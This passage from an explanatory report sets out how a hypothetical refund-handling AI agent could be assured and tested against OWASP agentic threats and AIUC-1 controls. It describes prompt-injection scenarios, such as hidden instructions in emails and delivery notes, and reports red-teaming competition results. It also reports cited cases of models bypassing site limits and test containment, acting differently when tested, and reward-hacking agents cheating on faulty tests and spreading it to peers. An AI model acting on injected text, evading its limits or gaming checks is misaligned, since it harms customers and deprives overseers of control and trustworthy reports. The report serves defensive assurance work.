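| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to a bought-in order lookup tool contains malicious code |
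| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from an attachment |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false note that a customer is "pre-approved" stays in memory and affects later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from a warehouse agent confirms that a return has arrived |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error in the returns data triggers hundreds of refunds |
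| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident but wrong summary leads an employee to approve a $900 refund unread |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its task and keeps issuing refunds nobody asked for |

According to the strong scope statement, the refund agent has no tool for running code, keeps no memory between emails and works with no other agents. An auditor who confirms this could set aside ASI05, most of ASI06, and ASI07. If the shop later connects a warehouse agent, ASI07 would apply again.

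OWASP's list is guidance with no pass mark, so someone has to turn each threat into a requirement, choose controls that meet it, and decide what evidence would show that the controls work.

In a **goal hijack**, text in an email changes what the agent is trying to do. A suitable requirement is that no email causes a refund that the order records don't support. Training the model can't guarantee this, so the shop should also put checks in ordinary code. Before paying, the payment tool can confirm that the order exists, belongs to the sender and has not already been refunded. The checks can't establish whether the kettle's lid was really cracked. The model still has to judge that, so a customer may get a refund by lying even if injected instructions fail.

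AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example and maps the risk to parts of AIUC-1. Control D003.1 covers which tools the agent may use and how the system validates its calls, D003.2 covers rate or transaction limits, and D003.3 covers records of tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions, D003.4, is a supplemental control that a company can select. In a separate test, D004.1, an assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

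Because of the word "or" in D003.2, the shop might satisfy the control with a $200 cap, which is a transaction limit, without limiting the number of refunds. An auditor who had read the scope statement would also ask for a cap on the daily total.

**Misuse of identity and privilege.** This threat often starts with a shortcut, such as an engineer in a hurry connecting the refund agent through the finance manager's login, which can also change bank details. The agent then has powers it doesn't need, and its refunds appear in the payment log under the finance manager's name. One of AIUC's proposed outcomes is that every agent has its own attributable identity and no more access than its task requires.

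The agent's legitimate access can also be misused. The agent must be able to look up any customer's order, but customers should see only their own. If the model decides which order to open, someone could write an email that persuades it to open another customer's order. It is safer for the lookup tool to take the customer's identity from the shop's login system, so that nothing written in an email can change it.

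For these two threats, an auditor could check the following:

| Threat | Control | Evidence | Part of AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | The payment tool rejects orders already refunded | Its code and settings, plus an attempted second refund | D003.1 |
| Goal hijack | A daily total for refunds | The setting, plus a log entry showing a refusal | D003.2 |
| Goal hijack | A log of every call to the payment tool | A sample of refunds matched against the log | D003.3 |
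| Identity and privilege | The agent has its own account with refund rights only | A list of permissions exported from the payment system | B007.1 and B007.2 |
| Identity and privilege | Lookup returns only the sender's orders | The tool's code and settings | A003.1 |
| Both | All of the above | An outside tester's attempts to get past them | D004.1 |

Many models can produce a written account of their reasoning, but AIUC advises treating these accounts as unverified because they may not reflect the steps the model actually took. A statement such as "the photo shows a cracked lid, so I approved the refund" would therefore not prove to an auditor why the agent paid. AIUC prefers execution records, which show what the agent received, which tools it called with which values, what they returned, who approved the action and what happened next.

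### How AIUC-1 is organised

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in July 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it assesses specific deployments of agents. The July 2026 revision has 51 requirements and 130 controls. For example, D003 is a requirement, and D003.1 is one of its controls. Other sources use these terms differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, for example, lists 49 "controls" for the January 2026 version, but these seem to be what AIUC calls requirements.

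The requirements fall into six domains:

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | Policies on input and output data, limits on data access, separation of customers' data |
| B. Security | Adversarial testing, access control, penetration testing |
| C. Safety | A list of risks, testing and approval before deployment, outside tests for harmful output |
| D. Reliability | Safeguards against unfounded answers, limits on tool calls |
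| E. Accountability | Plans for failures, approval of changes, checks on suppliers, logs |
| F. Society | Blocking help with malware, attack planning and weapons of mass destruction |

The requirements that apply depend on the agent's capabilities, its architecture and where it is deployed. D003 and D004 are central to the refund agent's assessment because it can pay customers, whereas an agent that only answers questions has no tool calls to restrict. An error at this stage affects every later step. If the shop describes its agent as a "customer support assistant" and doesn't mention the payment tool, the auditor may start with the wrong list of requirements.

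Some requirements are mandatory, but AIUC describes others as optional, including C007 (detecting and reviewing high-risk output), C009 (ways for people to intervene) and E013 (quality management). Two refund agents could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one vendor had been assessed on how its staff can intervene. It is surprising that this assessment is left to the vendor's choice when the agent can move money. The retailer should ask which optional requirements and supplemental controls the vendor selected.

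AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to *AIUC-1*, an entry in an anonymous wiki, the revision for the second quarter of 2026 focused on stronger security for MCP, agent permissions and third-party risk. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting models to tools and data. All three areas matter for the refund agent, which depends on connected tools, an account that can make payments, and a rented model. The next release, dated 15 July 2026, brought the standard to 51 requirements, two more than LatticeFlow AI counted in January.

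Quarterly revisions let AIUC-1 keep up with new attacks, but they also mean that a certificate a supplier shows in December 2026 may be based on the July release or a different one. The scope statement therefore has to name the release, not just say "AIUC-1 certified".

### Who decides what is in scope

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser objects that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify, and has similar discretion over tools, data flows and the deployment context. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope refers only to "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

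AIUC issued guidance on scoping in July 2026, the same month as its response to the Financial Stability Board. The response addresses much of what Zeltser raised. It defines an agent, separates the agent from the surrounding system, lists what a boundary can include and identifies the changes that should trigger a new review. A vendor and an auditor who followed it would write a scope statement close to the strong one above.

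The response doesn't settle the matter, though, because it is advice to a financial regulator's forum and does not bind a vendor seeking an AIUC-1 certificate. It also lists components that the boundary "may include", depending on the use case, so a vendor that wanted an easier audit could argue that its use case doesn't require including the summarising model. Guidance answers Zeltser only if auditors must apply it and can refuse a boundary that is too narrow.

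Part of the objection applies to every product certificate. A kettle manufacturer also chooses which kettle to submit, which is acceptable because the certificate names the model and buyers can check that theirs matches. A developer can choose which agent to certify on the same terms. Choosing which *parts* of the agent to certify is a bigger problem, because the developer could leave out an essential part, which a kettle manufacturer can't do. To address this, AIUC-1 would need to require that the scope include anything that can put text in front of the model or act on its output, and that the full scope statement, including its exclusions, be public.

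### Requirements that documents can satisfy

Even with a good scope, some requirements reveal more about the agent than others. One simple way to sort them is by whether the shop could meet them by writing documents, without changing or running the agent. Aguardic, which writes about automating AIUC-1 compliance, puts A001 and A002 in the group that needs only documents, because they call for terms of service, data processing agreements and privacy policies. The failure plans in E001 to E003 and the acceptable-use policy in E010 seem to belong there too.

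Some of these *should* be documents. If the refund agent pays out $10,000 overnight, the shop needs to know who can switch it off and who tells the customers. A written plan is the right way to settle that in advance, though it doesn't prevent any refunds.

Zeltser warns that some requirements in Domain C (safety) and Domain F (society) sound technical but involve judgement, and that documentation alone can satisfy them. But Aguardic lists F001 and F002 among the requirements that software can handle, by blocking requests for malware or help with an attack. Both may be right if one company can meet a requirement with a filter and another with a policy. The certificate would look the same in either case, so the retailer would have to ask which kind of evidence the auditor accepted for each requirement.

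HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, assesses a company's policies and procedures separately. Its draft requirement on security assessments of AI systems calls for exercises such as adversarial testing at least once a year. The assessor first checks whether the company has a policy on this, even an undocumented one, and then looks for evidence of a procedure. A company could do well on the first check and badly on the second, and the assessor would record both results.

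Other parts of AIUC-1 require safeguards in the running system, such as limits on tool calls, access controls and logs. Sensiba, which hopes to audit against the standard and so has an interest in its reputation, stresses that an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. This is much stronger evidence than a policy, because an auditor who reads the payment tool's code can be nearly certain that it refuses a $250 refund.

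The same review can't determine how the language model will respond to an email. Six of AIUC-1's requirements (B001, C010, C011, C012, D002 and D004) address this by calling for third-party tests of the agent, which Aguardic describes as the most expensive part of compliance.

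## Testing how the agent behaves

An outside tester who has the refund agent's scope statement still has to decide which emails to send, how many times to send each one, where to run the agent and how many failures to accept. No standard test method for agents settles these choices yet, although AgentStripes sets its own minimum tests. So two testers could both satisfy AIUC-1's call for third-party tests and learn very different amounts about the same agent.

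### Choosing the scenarios

A test of prompt injection combines a legitimate task with a harmful one. The agent starts on the legitimate task, such as answering a customer about a broken kettle, and then reads text meant to make it do the harmful one, such as refunding an order that doesn't qualify. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task. AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, works this way. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports experiments that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran with AgentDojo.

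A first set of scenarios for the refund agent might look like this:

| Scenario | What the tester sends or plants | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid complaint | A photo of a cracked lid and a matching order | Refund |
| Complaint outside the policy | The same photo, but the order is three years old | Polite refusal |
| Instruction in an email | A hidden line stating that every order now qualifies | No refund beyond the policy |
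| Instruction in a delivery note | The same line, typed at checkout | No refund beyond the policy |
| Repeated claim | A second email about a kettle the shop has already refunded | No second refund |
| Another customer's order | A request for details of someone else's purchase | No details disclosed |

The first two scenarios test ordinary work, because an agent that refused every request would also resist every attack. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, and 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs ended in a safety refusal. At that rate, 48 of the shop's 3,000 monthly emails would go unanswered.

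Each scenario also needs several wordings. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families of four, with small changes of names, order or layout within each family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three questions had 11 failures in total. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that the models had little trouble with the task.

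The scenarios can be wrong. Kelly and colleagues rejected 115 of 251 candidate families for faults such as ambiguous wording or an incorrect reference answer. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before relying on them. For the refund agent, a typical mistake would be a tester marking an order as ineligible when the shop's rules allow the refund. Someone at the shop should therefore confirm the correct outcomes before the tests start, without seeing the attacks.

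### Building a contained copy

The tester needs a copy of the refund agent that moves no money. A dummy payment tool can accept the same calls as the real one and record them, and the customers and orders can be invented. Everything else should match the scope statement, including the dated model version, both sets of prompts and the summarising model. The copy should be unable to reach the internet or real inboxes.

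This may seem excessive for an agent with three tools, but agents do things that nobody planned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
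- using URL shorteners to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, that Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, and that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), the detailed cases came from tasks unrelated to attacks, such as web search and form filling. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of these cases if the test instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits.

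Clear instructions are not enough if the containment is faulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched internet access on. It reports that 9 of the institute's 43 runs led to actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

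Those were tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, so nobody should expect the refund agent to behave like that. Even so, before the first attack, the tester should try to send an email and open a web page from inside the copy, and confirm that both attempts fail. A monitor can add a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects an attempt to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

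The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's technical tests evaluate the system's performance "in production". This could mean testing the live refund agent, where a successful attack would pay out real money and might expose a real customer's order, or testing an exact copy of the production configuration, which is safer and nearly as informative. The shop should settle which it is before signing the contract. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test; according to Upstox, Anthropic reported this of Claude Opus 4.6. The invented customers should therefore write like real ones.

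### Attacking the agent

A tester can reuse known attacks or develop new ones for the agent being tested, and this choice can matter more than any other. CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that had done well against AgentDojo's standard attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model and measured the results on the rest, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, although they weren't designed for them.

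The same agent had rates of 11% and 81% in the same month, a gap wide enough to suggest two different products. The 11% rate measured how well the model resisted attacks that its developer could already have known about.

The same problem affects defences added around a model, such as the shop's filter for hostile emails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for the finding that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily bypass defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. If the shop's supplier advertises that its filter stopped every attack in a public collection, the retailer learns very little about how well the filter would stop an attacker who can try it first.

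Public competitions can get many attackers to adapt at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan AI held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its policy, and attackers succeeded against every model on every type of violation they were asked to produce. Attacks through data that the agent reads succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through direct chat. Most attacks on the refund agent would come through data it reads.

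Dziemian and colleagues report on a later Gray Swan competition that covered only attacks through such data. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attackers succeeded at least once against every model, and that more capable models were not always safer. If the refund agent's provider swapped one model for another, the risk could change by a factor of 17 without any visible change in the quality of the replies.

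The drop from 27.1% to single digits may partly reflect a year of progress, but the two figures measure different things. The 2025 rates count sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. Counted by attempt, the success rate was only about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). In the later competition, an attack usually counted only if it made the agent take the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply.

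The second condition makes sense for an assistant whose user is the victim, but much less for the refund agent, because the attacker is the one reading the reply. For the refund agent, the relevant figure is how often a model took the harmful action at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice the published attack success rate against it. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

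Other features of the competition, however, made attacks easier than they would be in practice. The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas someone attacking the shop would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models.

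All these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The competition has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026, as well as a public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. A certifier still can't apply a rate from a competition to the refund agent, because that agent has its own prompts, tools and payment checks. But the certifier can use the same method of paying skilled people to attack the agent and letting them learn from their failures. The attacks are also worth reusing. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

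### Repeating each test

If the refund agent handles each email correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it handles *k* emails in a row correctly with probability *p*^*k*. When *p* is 99%, this is 90% for ten emails and 13% for two hundred. The formula also applies to the steps of one task. If looking up the order, judging the complaint, paying and replying each go right 99% of the time, all four go right about 96% of the time.

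The same arithmetic favors an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. At 0.5%, the lowest attack success rate in the later competition, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500.

Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times to compare models' accuracy on a single try with their consistency. They estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 runs right for only 85.8% of families on average. Small differences between models also grew when whole families were scored. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on whole families.

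The questions involved no tools, many were about pictures, and at least one model had got each of them wrong while Kelly and colleagues were writing them. The percentages therefore don't carry over to refunds, but the pattern probably does. One detail of it matters for security, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. It got 97.8% of single tries right. If its failures had been independent, it would have got all 16 runs right for about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70), but it did so for 92.4%.

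So *p*^*k* underestimates how reliable the agent is in ordinary work when failures cluster in this way. The refund agent might handle thousands of emails correctly but consistently mishandle one unusual kind. An attacker who finds that kind of email can keep sending it.

CAISI's results also show clustering. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one success on every task. Evidently, some tasks succeeded often and at least one hardly ever did.

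A tester therefore needs both many different emails and several runs of each. Across the models Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, which a single run would have caught. The rest came from questions it got wrong only some of the time, which a single run could easily have missed. But extra runs can't replace extra emails. If the outcome depends mostly on the email, running 100 emails nine times each produces 900 results but little more information than running each email once.

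### Grading the outcomes

The grader should look first at what the agent did. For most of the refund agent's scenarios, a short program can check the dummy payment tool's records for refunds on orders that didn't qualify. The agent's reply is weaker evidence, since an agent can write "I'm unable to refund this order" after refunding it.

Some outcomes need judgement, such as whether a reply gave away part of another customer's address. Dziemian and colleagues checked the agent's actions with code and had a language model score its replies from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A reply had to score above 7, a threshold they took from earlier competitions and did not tune on their own data. In the 2025 competition, automated graders made the first decision and human experts ruled on appeals.

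Language models make mistakes as graders, and for a certificate, being too lenient is worse than being too harsh. Kelly and colleagues graded with one model and had another review the answers it had marked wrong. The second model thought that only 3% of these might be correct or defensible. That check could catch a grader that was too harsh, but not one that was too lenient, because nobody gave the answers marked right the same review. The tester should read all the failures and a random sample of the passes by hand.

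A test can also have a mixed result. A hostile email might persuade the model to request a $250 refund, which the payment tool refuses because of its cap. The system passed because the shop lost nothing, but the model was still fooled. A good report would record the two results separately, because a retailer who plans to raise the cap to $1,000 would want to know about the model's failure.

### Setting a pass mark

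The tester and the shop should agree on the pass mark before the first run, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons not to count a failure. The number of tests limits how strict the mark can be.

If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent tests produce no failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

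| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A pass mark can allow some failures. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% takes roughly 470 tests instead of 300. Grading errors also loosen the bound. If the grader catches only four failures in five, 300 clean tests support a bound of 1.25% rather than 1%.

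One mark for the whole test would hide important differences between tasks. CAISI's average of 57% covered five harmful tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and their success rates differed widely. The refund agent should have separate marks for unauthorised payments, disclosure of customers' data and ordinary complaints. The mark for complaints can be fairly generous, because an employee can correct a wrongly refused refund. It could also take human performance into account. People working without tools got 9% wrong even on the simple questions that Kelly and colleagues kept for their final set.

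Retesting needs a rule too. If the agent fails and the shop repairs it and retests it on the same 300 emails, the repair may work only for those emails. Using fresh emails solves that problem, but repeated attempts still give the agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The report should state how many times the agent took the test.

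### Testing agents together

All of this assumes the refund agent works alone, as its scope statement confirms. Many companies now run groups of agents that read one another's work, and testing a single agent can miss behavior that appears only in a group.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

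Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave them a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

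Catching one agent's cheating did not always stop others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

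These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often this would start by itself in a working company. But it could happen at the shop. Suppose the shop runs ten copies of the refund agent with a shared log of closed cases, and one copy pays a refund outside the policy. The log marks the case "resolved, customer satisfied", and the other nine copies read it. To test for this, the tester would plant such an entry and compare the agents' decisions with and without it. None of the scenarios in the first table would reveal the problem.

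### What certifiers disclose

Certifiers and their customers mostly publish the number of tests. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC's test set has more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios and is updated quarterly. Fieldguide mentions "thousands" of scenarios. Neither reports how often the attacks succeeded.

KPMG gave slightly more detail in August 2026. Its certified agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered unfounded answers, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. The agent interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work, according to CFO Dive. Perhaps many of AIUC's 5,000 scenarios didn't apply to it. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG's US firm, told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities,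 and that the certificate doesn't eliminate risk.

That is a good result, but a buyer can't calculate a failure rate from it. "No critical or major vulnerabilities" could still mean any number of minor ones, and KPMG didn't define the grades in its announcement. It also didn't give the number of distinct scenarios among the 900 tests, the number of repeats, the model version or the pass mark. It is also unclear how the agent did at first. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps a company close gaps in its policies and safeguards before running the technical tests.

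On the most favourable reading, the 900 tests were independent and the agent passed them all, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3/900, or 0.33%. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 messages a day could fail 33 times a day, and the refund agent, with 3,000 emails a month, could fail ten times a month. If the 900 tests were split evenly among nine categories, each category would have only 100, and the upper bound for prompt injection would be about 3%. A buyer who cares mainly about prompt injection should therefore ask how many tests covered it rather than rely on the total.

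Even these bounds are too optimistic against attackers, because they hold only for messages drawn at random from the same source as the tests. Attackers search for a message that works and then reuse it. In the later Gray Swan competition, successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The most robust models failed on about 1% of attempts or fewer, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If the refund agent behaved like that, fifty copies of one working email would bring in about 25 refunds, or $5,000 if each reached the cap.

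For this reason, the effort needed for the first successful attack may be more useful to a buyer than the share of attacks that failed. If two experienced testers worked on the refund agent for ten days and got their first improper refund on day six, the retailer could weigh that effort against what a thief stands to gain.

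## Rating the organisation and the autonomy it grants

A maturity level condenses test results, audit findings or a supplier's own answers into one number. That number may describe the organisation that runs an agent, the freedom the organisation gives the agent, or one release of the agent's software. A level of one kind is weak evidence about the other two. A shop might oversee AI very well and, for that reason, have an employee approve every refund its agent proposes, which would put the agent near the bottom of an autonomy scale. A careless competitor could let the same release pay refunds of any size, which would put it at the top.

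### What the organisational models measure

OWASP introduced its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in June 2026, in the report it now publishes as *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The model has two scales, one for the kind of agent an organisation uses and one for how well the organisation governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists these tiers on the first scale, which also extends to multi-agent systems and to federated ones, where agents from separate organisations or platforms work together:

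| Tier | Kind of agent | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI that nobody approved | Staff paste customers' emails into a private chatbot account |
| AT1 | Assistant that a vendor built in and controls | A drafting aid inside the email program |
| AT2 | AI platform connected to the organisation's data, unable to run arbitrary code | A search assistant that reads order records |
| AT3 | Agent that an employee configures without programming | A returns agent that a manager assembled from menus |
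| AT4 | Agent that writes and runs code | A coding agent with an engineer's cloud access |
| AT5 | Custom agent built in-house | The refund agent |

The tiers mostly reflect who builds and controls the agent, so an agent in a higher tier isn't always more dangerous. The manager's returns agent could do more damage than the refund agent if it had access to the bank account and no cap. The same agent can also be in different tiers for different organisations. The refund agent is AT5 for the shop but probably AT1 or AT2 for the retailer that buys it, although both receive the same hostile emails.

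The governance scale runs from Level 0 to Level 3. At Level 0, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents bring their own risks. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits. At Level 2, it has formal policies and requires a person to take part in high-impact decisions, but monitors agents only periodically. At Level 3, it monitors agents in real time, can pause them and enforces its policies in software.

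An organisation finds its agent's tier, then checks it against its own governance level on a grid of green, yellow and red cells. If governance is too weak for the tier, the organisation can add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls suffice. Suppose the shop is at Level 1 and the refund agent falls in a red cell. Live monitoring might take months to build, but the shop could cut the agent's $200 limit for refunds without approval to zero the same day.

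*An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) looks more closely at what the agent does. It starts from a zero trust model by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under zero trust, nobody gets access merely by being inside the company's network. CISA's model mainly covers who can reach a resource, so it misses much of the risk from the refund agent, which is allowed to use the payment tool but may still pay the wrong person.

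Mok and colleagues keep CISA's five areas (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and its four levels, from "traditional" to "optimal". They define 41 security functions for agents, nine of which have no counterpart in CISA's model. An organisation also rates each action its agents can take as high, moderate or low on seven risk factors:

- how hard the action is to reverse
- how immediate its effect is
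- how sensitive the data is
- whether it communicates with the outside
- the agent's privileges
- the agent's autonomy
- how much the action affects

Two high ratings normally make an action high-risk. A $150 refund reaches the customer's account without anyone's approval, so it would score high on immediacy and autonomy. The shop could then allow it only under conditions, such as the payment tool's checks on the order, or prohibit it if no control reduced the risk enough. But if the shop counts an employee's approval when it rates autonomy, that rating falls, only one high factor remains, and the formula classes the refund as needing no approval. The shop should therefore rate the action as if the control were not there.

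*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) is about companies that lose track of their agents. Its Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels and covers 12 domains, drawing on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The paper identifies five patterns of sprawl: agents that duplicate each other, agents nobody approved, agents without an owner, permissions that grow over time, and chains of delegation that nobody monitors. If the engineer who ran an earlier refund agent has left and that agent can still make payments, the shop has an agent without an owner, and no test of the current release would reveal it.

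### Who assigns the level

| Model | Who rates | Evidence for the level | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | The organisation | Its own view of its agents and governance | None reported at the launch |
| Mok and colleagues | The organisation | Whatever it decides to collect | Expert review, and a comparison with 38 attack cases |
| Acharya | Nobody, in the validation | The simulation's design sets the level | 750 simulation runs |

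In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme objects that OWASP's grid doesn't record who checked a claim, so a self-declared governance Level 3 shares a cell with one that outsiders have tested. Saleme would add a scale that grades the evidence and limits what each grade can support. For example, suppose a payment system is supposed to enforce a $200 cap, and a tester sees it reject a $250 request on arrival. The tester can report that rejection but can't conclude that the system enforces the cap, because they didn't check which payments went through in the end.

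*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) rates a deployment on five levels according to the evidence it can produce on demand about a specific decision, such as why the agent refunded a particular kettle on 3 June. A shop whose staff need two days to piece together the answer would rank low, however good its policies. This rating would be more useful to the retailer than most organisational ratings. *The CASE Framework* (2026) criticises the usual models, including Acharya's, for measuring whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they are the right ones.

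Mok and colleagues intend their model for companies that want to track their own progress, and self-assessment is reasonable for that purpose. They state that the model is not a certification framework. They leave terms such as "real time" for each organisation to define, because a factory's control system and an office workflow need very different speeds. One organisation could therefore stop a rogue agent within a second and another within an hour, and both could report the same level. A certifier would have to replace each of these terms with a number.

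Even with fixed terms, nobody knows whether two assessors would agree on a level. Naik and colleagues reviewed maturity, readiness and governance models for agents, including Mok's and Acharya's, and found no reported data for any of them on whether assessors agree when assigning levels.

### Expert review, attack cases and simulation

Eleven security experts met six times between January and June 2026 to review drafts of Mok and colleagues' model. They reached agreement by discussion, without formal votes or scores. Five of them came from quasi-governmental agencies and one ran an AI security company, so the review may have caught requirements that no real security team could meet. It probably also improved the wording, but it couldn't show whether the levels predict anything.

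Mok and colleagues then compared the new model with 38 cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. They broke the cases into stages and kept the 211 stages that an organisation's controls might address. CISA's model had nothing directly relevant to 126 of them, mostly prompt injection and misuse of an agent's tools. The new model addressed 95 of those 126. Two people judged every stage independently and agreed on 84% of them for the new model (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This is decent agreement, but it covers only whether the model mentions a relevant control. They did not judge which level a company has reached. A stage counts as addressed even if the control would not stop the attack. No organisation has used the new model yet.

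Acharya reports much stronger figures, but they come from simulations. Companies at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1 and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively. The differences between levels all had effect sizes above 2, which means that the averages were more than two standard deviations apart. Such a gap is much less remarkable in a simulation than it would be among real companies, because the modeller has to specify in advance how governance affects incidents, and the output largely reflects that choice. The 750 runs covered five scenarios at five levels, or 30 runs per combination if Acharya divided them evenly. More runs would have made the averages more precise, but not the assumptions more accurate. Better evidence would come from rating real companies and counting their incidents over the following year, which nobody appears to have done for any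 of these models.

### Mean or minimum

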